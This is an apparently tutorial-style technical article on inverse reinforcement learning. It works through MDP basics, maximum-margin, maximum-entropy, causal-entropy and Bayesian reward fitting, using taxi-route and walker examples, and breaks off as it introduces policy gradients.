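# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward from human demonstrations, and what changes when the learner interacts with the person

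## The problem and the concepts it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The inferred goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for those that are better for the agent. Reinforcement learning, the older and better-known problem, starts instead with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

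For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. The traces show which roads the drivers took, but not why. A driver may be trading time against safety, stress, fuel and wear on the car, in proportions nobody has written down. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns, and looked for the weights on those counts that best explained the trips. They could then convert the weights into equivalent driving time. Each additional road segment, for instance, counted as 1.4 extra seconds regardless of its length, a small penalty on routes made up of many short streets.

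On trips not used to fit these weights, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. A model in which drivers choose the fastest roads scored 72.4%. The modest gap suggests that speed accounts for most, but not all, of what a taxi driver wants from a route.

### A Markov decision process with the reward missing

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, and a horizon or discount. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner (the system that infers the reward) receives every part of the MDP except the reward. It also receives a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions produced by a demonstrator (many papers say "expert"). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding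 the reward that best explains the demonstrator's policy or, where only trajectories are available, the observed behaviour. The definition doesn't specify what "best explains" means, and methods differ largely in how they define it.

The basic terms look like this on the Pittsburgh roads.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation the demonstrator is in | The road segment the taxi is on, one of over 300,000 |
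| Action | A choice open to the demonstrator in a state | Turning left at the next intersection |
| Dynamics | The transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which say where each action leads | A left turn leads to the left-hand road with probability 1 |
| Policy | A rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ giving the probability of each action in each state | At this junction, left with probability 0.7, straight on with 0.3 |
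| Return | The sum of rewards along one trajectory | Minus the total cost of the trip |
| Discount | A factor $\gamma$ that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future | With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay ten segments ahead counts for about 0.35 of the same delay now |

The taxi model needs no discount, because a trip ends at its destination and incurs no penalty after that. Different trips have different destinations, so strictly each one is its own MDP. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a single set of weights holds across all of them, so thousands of trips can count as evidence about the same preferences. The formal definition also assumes that the learner sees every state and action correctly. In practice, the GPS data were so sparse that the researchers used a statistical filter to place the taxis on the map, and they threw out roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular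 or too noisy.

Two further quantities turn single rewards into a judgement about the future. The value function gives the return that a policy earns on average from a given state onward:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

If the reward is minus the minutes spent driving, and a driver who takes the highway from a certain junction needs ten more minutes, the value of that junction under the driver's policy is −10. The Q-function fixes the next action as well and follows the policy only afterwards:

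$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')$$

At the same junction, the highway might have a Q-value of −10 and the side streets −12. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state, so here it always takes the highway.

That "every time" is a nuisance for anyone working backwards from data. One recorded trip through the side streets would have probability zero under the model, and no amount of fitting repairs that. The common remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy, $H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is large when a policy spreads its choices and zero when it always does the same thing. Adding $\sigma H$ to the reward at each step, with $\sigma$ setting the size of the bonus, makes some spreading worthwhile. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the policy that results,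 usually called soft-optimal:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Here the Q-values include future bonuses. If they are −10 for the highway and −12 for the alternative at the junction, the driver takes the highway 73% of the time with $\sigma = 2$ and about 98% of the time with $\sigma = 0.5$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one, and as $\sigma$ grows, the two choices become equally likely. Better actions are more likely, but the driver can still take a detour, which the earlier model ruled out, so the learner can weigh a detour as evidence about the reward.

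Reinforcement learning finds a policy when the reward is known. In Q-learning, one of its basic methods, the system acts, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the reward plus the discounted best Q-value available from the new state. In chess the reward is easy to write down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs trained by playing against themselves have surpassed every human player. Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state, as one would train a model to label photographs. It does not assume that the demonstrator's actions were good. It takes little computation, but small errors can carry the cloned policy into states that no demonstration covered.

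### Reasons for wanting the reward

Cloning is simpler than recovering a reward, so the extra step needs a justification. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed using it to find out what reward a natural system is optimising and to acquire skilled behaviour from someone who already has it. The natural systems can be people or animals, and teaching slides from McGill University (2024) include foraging bees and singing birds among their examples.

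The case for building agents this way is that rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a highway driver cares about: a safe following distance, staying clear of the curb and of pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both could drive, neither believed they could say how much weight each of these should get. They reported that engineers adjust the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks right. The engineer's own judgment then determines what counts as good behaviour, which the reward was supposed to do.

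Ng and Russell also claimed more generally that a reward defines a task better than a policy does because it is more "succinct, robust, and transferable", a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Abbeel and Ng repeat the wording but more accurately call the claim a presupposition of the field of reinforcement learning. The three properties are best considered separately.

In the taxi case, the reward is plausibly more compact than the policy. It consists of twenty-two weights and a fixed penalty per segment, whereas the policy would have to specify a choice on each of 300,000 road segments for every destination. But a useful reward need not be compact. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the same kind of problem at world scale, with a 16–24% improvement in route quality. According to Rawat and Rust, its reward had 360 million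 parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips.

The argument from transfer is stronger. Arora and Doshi point out that a slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays the same. If a bridge closes, a policy that sends taxis over it is wrong and doesn't provide an alternative. The reward's weights on road types and turns still apply, and a planner can use them to find the next-best route. Economists rely on the same reasoning. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of the Danish car market, where the tax on new cars had long been very high and had barely varied, so past behaviour alone could not be used to predict the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens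 better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

That prediction, like the one about the closed bridge, is only as reliable as the estimated preferences. None of the 22 counts in the taxi model measures congestion, so if the closure diverts heavy traffic onto one road, the learned weights can't be used to predict how strongly drivers would prefer to avoid it. The true reward transfers to new situations, but whether the inferred reward also transfers depends on how close it is to the true one, which demonstrations alone often cannot determine.

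### Earlier versions of the same question

Control engineers had asked this question decades earlier. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, worked back from an optimal policy and the constraints on it to the criterion that would produce it, in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the general problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law (a policy, in the vocabulary used here) is optimal. He solved it completely for a narrow class of systems with linear dynamics that do not change over time, a linear control law, quadratic costs, a single control variable and a state the controller can measure in full.

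A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the question to people. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, they asked what criterion, if any, a person steering a machine is optimising. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with optimisation. They also recognised that with a free choice of cost function, one can declare any control system optimal, including an unstable one. Their solution was to restrict in advance which systems and costs would count.

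Economists came to the same problem in a different way. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust estimated the model with what he called a nested fixed point algorithm, in which an outer search proposes reward parameters and an inner calculation solves the MDP for each proposal. Economists call this structural estimation because it tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour as well as the pattern of behaviour.

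Rust's approach leads to the same formula for choice probabilities as the entropy bonus, but economists and machine-learning researchers explain the randomness differently. In the economic version, Zurcher always picks the best action, and his choices look random only because he can see things about each bus that the economist cannot. In the machine-learning version, randomness is part of what the demonstrator wants, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the next choice, but it does matter for using the fitted reward to judge how well off a person is.

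### The procedure and its possible aims

Most methods follow the same cycle:

1. Fit a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour looks good.
2. Train a policy on that reward.
3. Compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, and return to step 1 if they still differ.

The cycle produces both a reward and a policy, and people run it for different ends.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the demonstrator's reward itself, as it was for Rust studying Zurcher and would be for a biologist studying a bee. This is the hardest goal to meet from demonstrations, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Success is also hard to measure. Arora and Doshi note that comparing the numbers in the inferred and true rewards is misleading, since rescaling a reward changes its numbers without changing the optimal behaviour.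 Counting the states where the two policies agree is also misleading, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin a task. They settle on the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the policy trained on the inferred reward, with both values computed under the true reward. Researchers can calculate it only on test problems where they know the true reward. Even then, an error of zero shows only that the learned policy is as good as the demonstrator's in that environment, and the inferred reward may still be wrong.

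Many engineers need only a policy as good as the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can achieve this without identifying the reward. Suppose the learner's routes have the same average value as the demonstrator's for every listed feature, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Then both earn the same average return under any weights on those features, so the learner does not need to know the true weights. This guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the listed features. Otherwise, the learner's possible shortfall grows with the part of the reward that the features do not capture.

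A learner may also want a policy for acting alongside the demonstrator. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car on an entry ramp that has to merge ahead of or behind a car already on the freeway. Instead of copying the other driver's policy, the merging car uses that driver's preferences about speed and safety to predict whether the driver will brake or hold steady. It then chooses actions that serve its own goals. A learner's goals can also be hostile, as in work they cite on slipping past a perimeter patrol by learning what the patrollers prefer. In both cases, the learner is part of the demonstrator's surroundings. Once the car starts to merge, the other driver responds to it, and trajectories recorded on an empty road may no longer predict what that driver does.

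## Fitting a reward to demonstrations

To fit a reward, we have to decide what form it can take, how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on it, and how to compare the fit of candidate rewards. A walker's choice among three routes across a field is an example small enough to calculate by hand.

| Route | Length | Mud | Trips out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 |

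The walker usually avoids the shortest route, presumably because of the mud, and rarely takes the longest. A fitted reward should quantify the walker's dislike of both mud and distance.

### The form of the reward

The most flexible form of reward is a table with a separate number for every state. Three numbers, one per route, could reproduce the walker's habits exactly, but they would be useless for a fourth route. Weighted features generalize better. If the reward of a route is $\theta_L \cdot \text{length} + \theta_M \cdot \text{mud}$, it can be calculated for any new route from its length and mud. But as with congestion in the taxi model, the weights can't represent a dislike of anything that isn't included as a feature.

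The two forms can be mixed. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on the Pittsburgh taxis, gave each road segment its own feature alongside the shared ones, to account for whatever made drivers like or avoid it. The paper also duplicated features by time of day, so that interstate driving at rush hour could have its own weight. With so many weights, the model could have memorised the training trips, so the paper added a penalty that grows with the square of each weight.

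A neural network can compute the reward directly from a description of the state, even raw pixels, so nobody has to list features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one of the two standard justifications for maximum entropy fitting, feature matching, holds only when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Networks still seem to work well in practice, and researchers have used them to learn rewards for simulated robots with continuous movements.

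### The model of the demonstrator

Ng and Russell's first algorithms assume that the demonstrator always takes an optimal action. If all ten of the walker's trips were optimal, the three routes would have to tie, so that $2\theta_L + \theta_M = 3\theta_L = 4\theta_L$. This holds only if both weights are zero.

Most later methods therefore allow for error. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp\{\alpha Q^*(s,a)\}$, where $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the optimal policy and $\alpha$, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the demonstrator favors better actions. The formula allows for a mistake in the current action but values each action as if every later one will be optimal.

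Another option is to give each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on an example with three equally good paths between two points, where two of the paths share their first road. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly between the two roads at the first junction, so the separate path gets half and the others get a quarter each. These probabilities change for the return journey, although the paths are the same. The trajectory model gives each path a third in both directions. The Boltzmann model's fault, known as label bias, can make the best route less probable than a worse one that passes fewer junctions.

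The soft-optimal policy also gives each route a probability of one third here, because the entropy bonus for the further choice along the shared road makes that road worth $\log 2$ more. In the field, the walker makes only one choice, so all of these models give the same probabilities. How badly they describe real human error comes up later.

### Inequalities and a margin

For an exactly optimal demonstrator, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises every reward that would explain a given policy. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rederive the result for a reward that depends only on the state. Let $r$ be the list of state rewards, $P_*$ the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrated actions, and $P_a$ the same table if the demonstrator took action $a$ everywhere. The values of the states under the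 demonstrated policy satisfy

$$v = r + \gamma P_* v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = (I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} r.$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state:

$$(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1}\, r \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a,$$

with one inequality per state. Everything except $r$ is known, and $r$ enters linearly.

Suppose there are two places and a demonstrator who always goes to place 2 and stays there. Place 2 is worth $r_2/(1-\gamma)$ and place 1 is worth $r_1 + \gamma r_2/(1-\gamma)$. The difference between them is $r_2 - r_1$, so the inequalities reduce to $r_2 \ge r_1$, which doesn't determine how large either reward is. Setting all rewards equal also satisfies the inequalities, in this MDP and in any other.

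To choose among the survivors, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the demonstrated action wins clearly. In each state they took the gap between the demonstrated action and its closest rival, and they maximised the sum of these gaps:

$$\max_r \;\sum_s \min_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} r\big]_s \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and to $|r(s)| \le r_{\max}$. Here $a^*(s)$ is the demonstrated action. The bound on $r$ is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every gap. The penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes most rewards to zero, on the view that a simple reward is more plausible. Replacing each minimum with an extra variable that must lie below all the gaps in that state turns the problem into a linear programme, which standard software solves.

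If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too large, the recovered reward is zero everywhere. In the two-place example, the objective is $2(r_2 - r_1) - \lambda(|r_1| + |r_2|)$. Any $\lambda$ below 2 gives $r_2 = r_{\max}$ and $r_1 = -r_{\max}$, while any $\lambda$ above 2 makes both rewards zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and suggest searching for a value just below it, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

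They tested the programme on a 16-by-16 grid where moves went astray 10% of the time. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, compared with roughly 0 for a random guess, and its optimal policy agreed with the demonstrator's in 94% of the cells. The disagreements in the other 6% must come from ties or rounding errors, since the constraints make the demonstrator's policy optimal under any reward that satisfies them. The calculation took 1.65 seconds. But the learner started with the correct action for every cell, which is far more information than a few recorded trips would provide.

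For records of real behaviour, often only a zero reward satisfies the inequalities. One cause is that the demonstrator switches goals, as the snake in the video game does when new food appears. Zhu and colleagues cut the record at these switches and fit a separate reward to each segment, using only the states visited in it.

The walker's inconsistency is different, and the simplest way around it is to treat route B as the policy and ignore the other two trips. The inequalities then give $\theta_M \le \theta_L \le 0$. With both weights confined between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the margin is largest at $\theta_L = -0.5$ and $\theta_M = -1$, where B's reward exceeds that of each other route by 0.5. A unit of mud then lowers the reward as much as two units of length. This answer doesn't depend on how often the walker took A or C.

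### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method uses the frequencies. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's condition that the model's average feature totals equal the demonstrator's, but many distributions over routes satisfy that condition. Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver whose trips in one month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that one.

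Their remedy was to pick, from all the distributions that match, the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. Write $f_\zeta$ for the feature totals of trajectory $\zeta$ and $\tilde f$ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$. Attaching multipliers $\theta$ and $\mu$ to the two constraints and setting the derivative for each trajectory to zero gives

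$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \mu = 0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}).$$

So the multipliers are reward weights, and $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the return. A trajectory whose return is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as probable, and trajectories with equal returns are equally probable.

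It remains to find the weights. The distribution that satisfies the constraints is also the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, so the learner can maximise their average log probability, $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average of the features, which leaves

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta.$$

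The gradient is the demonstrated feature expectations minus the predicted ones. If the model predicts more mud than the walker walked through, the next step lowers the weight on mud. When actions have deterministic outcomes, every local maximum of $L$ is a global maximum, so small enough steps lead to the best weights from any starting point.

For the walker, the demonstrated average length is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 3$, and the average mud is 0.1. With both weights at zero the model gives each route a probability of one third, and so predicts an average length of 3 and average mud of 0.33. The first gradient is

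$$(3 - 3,\;\; 0.1 - 0.33) \approx (0,\; -0.23).$$

The gradient for length is zero because the walker covers the same average distance as one choosing at random. The walker may still care about length, since it avoids a short route and a long route equally often and the two effects on the average cancel. Once the mud weight moves, the gradient for length is no longer zero. After a full step to $(0, -0.23)$, the model gives A a probability of 0.28 and B and C 0.36 each, its predicted length rises to 3.07, and the gradient for length becomes −0.07. If we fitted mud alone and left the length weight at zero, the model would give B and C equal probabilities, although the walker takes B eight times as often as C.

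The steps end when both averages match. Here the weights can also be calculated directly from the ratios of the probabilities. B is 8 times as probable as C and one unit shorter, so $\theta_L = -\log 8 \approx -2.08$. A is as probable as C but two units shorter, so mud must offset those two units, and $\theta_M \approx -4.16$. Mud therefore counts as much as two units of length, as it does under the largest margin, but only because the walker takes A and C equally often. With 15 trips in 100 on A, 80 on B and 5 on C, the maximum entropy weights would make mud count as much as 1.6 units of length.

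If a walker took B 98 times in 100, and A and C once each, the fitted weights would be more than twice as large, but the exchange rate between them would be the same. Large weights may reflect consistent choices, strong preferences or both, and the data can't separate the two.

A city's road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues used two sweeps instead. The first sweep works backwards from the destination and adds up the exponentiated returns of all continuations from each road segment. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn. The second sweep works forwards from the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment, which determines the predicted features.

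When the reward is a neural network, its derivative with respect to the network's parameters replaces the features. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the gradient in this general form, as the difference between averages over the demonstrations and over the policy's trajectories. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to payment fraud, treating fraudsters as the demonstrators. It estimates the predicted features from samples and alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

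### Random outcomes

The derivation so far assumes that each action has only one possible result. To handle random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated return by the probability of its transitions. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the approximation can give absurd results.

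Suppose a driver can take a main road with a return of −4, or a shortcut over a drawbridge. The shortcut returns −2 if the bridge is down and −14 if it is up, with equal chances, for an average of −8. The 2008 formula gives the shortcut a weight of $0.5e^{-2} + 0.5e^{-14} \approx 0.068$ and the main road $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, so it predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 79% of the time. The formula averages after taking the exponential, so the −14 outcome adds almost nothing to the shortcut's weight. If a driver stays on the main road because its average return is better, a learner using this formula would wrongly infer that the driver dislikes the shortcut for some other reason.

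The correction came in 2010. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, the sum of the entropies of the individual action choices:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

"Causal" means that each action depends only on the states seen so far (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of a whole trajectory, rather than its causal entropy, favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, whether or not the demonstrator likes risk. This is because the entropy of a trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions.

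Maximising causal entropy under the same feature constraints gives a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the task:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

with $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\{Q(s,a) - V(s)\}$. This is the soft-optimal policy with $\sigma = 1$. The average over next states now comes before the exponential, so the shortcut enters at its true average of −8 and the driver takes it about 2% of the time. The gradient is still demonstrated minus predicted feature expectations. If every action has a certain result, the method reduces to the 2008 one.

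Ziebart and colleagues also proved that their causal model has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, of any method that predicts actions one at a time, over all behaviour consistent with the feature averages. They then tested it on simulated chases, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Moves could fail, and each agent had its own preference for meeting or avoiding each of the others. Across six sets of parameters, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the older approach. The simulated agents followed near-optimal policies, so the result is stronger evidence that the model handles randomness well than that it describes how people act.

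Luck in a small sample can also make the demonstrated feature averages impossible for any policy to match. For example, the bridge might be lowered on nine of a driver's ten crossings, more often than expected under the dynamics. Gleave and Toyer note that the equivalence between matching features and maximising likelihood relies on the demonstrated transitions following the true probabilities, which is a reasonable approximation only for large data sets.

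### A distribution over rewards

Both criteria so far return a single reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead gave every candidate reward a probability. In their example, an action leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of these states could explain why the demonstrator keeps choosing that action, and the behaviour gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

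The calculation begins with a prior $P(R)$, which expresses what the learner assumes about rewards before seeing any behaviour. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range alike. A Laplacian prior concentrates on values near zero and suits problems where most states hardly matter, and a beta prior can express the expectation of a few valuable goals among many poor states. Observed state–action pairs then update the prior through the Boltzmann model:

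$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp\{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\}}{\sum_{a}\exp\{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a;R)\}}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout, so the formula doesn't apply to someone who is still learning the task or who explores on purpose.

With $\alpha = 1$ and a uniform prior over the two weights, the most probable pair for the walker is again (−2.08, −4.16), but (−1.5, −3) is 74% as probable and (−3, −6) is 57% as probable. Ten trips therefore leave considerable doubt about how strong the walker's preferences are. After a hundred trips in the same proportions, (−1.5, −3) would be only 5% as probable as the best pair. Maximum entropy fitting returns (−2.08, −4.16) in both cases and doesn't indicate how much evidence supports the estimate.

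In larger problems nobody can work out the posterior exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start with a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, slightly different from the current one.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal, and if it isn't, repair it with a few steps of planning.
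4. Move to the proposal with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Otherwise stay put, and in either case return to step 2.

Over many steps, the walk visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Step 3 saves most of the computation, because a small change in the reward usually changes the policy little or not at all.

A learner that has sampled a thousand rewards from the posterior must still choose one policy to follow. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. They also proved that Ng and Russell's programme, whose penalty on $|r(s)|$ is equivalent to a Laplacian prior, finds the most probable reward under that prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

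In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate, and it led to better policies. The demonstrations came from two deliberately imperfect simulated agents, which made the test hard for a method that assumes optimal behaviour. One agent had stopped learning before it reached the optimum, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

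### The taxi comparison

The 2008 taxi study is still useful as history because it compared several of these ideas on human behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues used a fifth of the usable trips for fitting and the other 7,403 for testing. One competing method was maximum margin planning, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, which bases its margin on how much the learned behaviour differs from the demonstrated behaviour. Another used the Boltzmann model, which the researchers tested on both its most probable route and the route that scored best under its fitted weights.

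| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Predictions at least 90% shared | Average log probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy matches about one percentage point more of the distance on drivers' actual routes than the Boltzmann model does when the Boltzmann model uses its highest-reward route. The difference is statistically significant but matters little to anyone who wants one suggested route. The gap in probabilities is larger. Average log probability differs by 1.06, which means that, on a typical trip, maximum entropy gave the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability. The comparison tests the Boltzmann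 model of choice, not Bayesian averaging, because each fitted model used a single set of weights.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports higher scores from the same drivers, with 82.6% of distance shared and 61.0% of predictions at least 90% shared. The fastest-route baseline hardly changed, at 72.5% and 44.0%, so the test trips were probably no easier. But Ziebart and colleagues made several changes at once, training on 80% of the trips and adding traffic reports, times of day and the separate features for each segment, so we can't tell from the route scores which change helped most.

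The paper isolates the effect of context (time of day, day of week and traffic reports) on predicting the next turn when the destination is known. Over 55,725 decisions, the model was right 91.0% of the time without context and 93.2% with it. The best model that only counted past turns at each junction was right 86.2% of the time. Counting did much worse on whole routes, where its predictions shared about 62% of their distance with the actual routes, because many combinations of junction and destination had few or no precedents.

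The reward model had no such lead in guessing where a taxi was going. After a tenth of the trip, its guess was off by 6.7 km on average, against 7.7 km for an earlier system called Predestination, which assumes that people head efficiently towards their goals. After 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 4.5 km against 4.7 km.

### What speaks for each criterion

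Margin methods suit a demonstrator who is close to optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls them highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues add a practical argument from neuroscience, where laboratories base later analyses and experiments on a reward fitted to an animal's behaviour. If the fitting problem is convex, every laboratory gets the same optimal score, whereas a search that can stop at a local optimum may not give them all the same score. Maximum entropy fitting is also convex when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so this is more an argument against neural network rewards than against maximum entropy.

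The case for maximum entropy is much stronger when the demonstrations are imperfect. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues simulated five flights by a helicopter trying to hover, with noise added to the controls, and fitted one cost function to the flights by maximum margin and another by maximum causal entropy. The controller trained on the maximum margin cost performed poorly under the true cost, because no cost function makes such erratic flights optimal. The controller trained on the maximum causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. The researchers could guarantee in advance that it would do at least as well on problems like this one, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Maximum causal entropy also works with neural networks and large state spaces, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

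Bayesian fitting is worth the extra computation when demonstrations are few or the learner has useful prior knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir built a prior for adventure games in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked. The spread of the posterior also shows which rewards remain plausible, so a cautious learner can avoid actions that would be disastrous under any of them. The method has been hard to scale because the learner must keep track of an optimal policy as the sampled reward changes. As of 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer, researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states. Later samplers have extended it to continuous states.

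## Training a policy on the fitted reward

A reward only scores behaviour, so the learner still needs a policy that earns a high score. If there are only three routes to choose from, it can compare their scores and pick the best. A robot arm has too many possible movements to list, so its learner has to improve a policy by trial and error. The standard tool is the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to a policy's parameters raise its expected return fastest.

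### The policy gradient

Write $\phi$ for the policy's parameters, $P_\phi(\zeta)$ for the probability of trajectory $\zeta$ and $R(\zeta)$ for its return. The expected return is $J(\phi) = \sum_\zeta P_\phi(\zeta) R(\zeta)$. Since $\nabla P_\phi = P_\phi \nabla \log P_\phi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_\zeta P_\phi(\zeta)\,R(\zeta)\,\nabla \log P_\phi(\zeta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\zeta) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

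The second step works because $\log P_\phi$ is a sum of log probabilities for the starting state, the transitions and the actions, and only the action terms depend on $\phi$. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient by running its policy and averaging, without knowing the dynamics. Subtracting a constant (a baseline) from every return makes the estimate much less noisy without changing its average.

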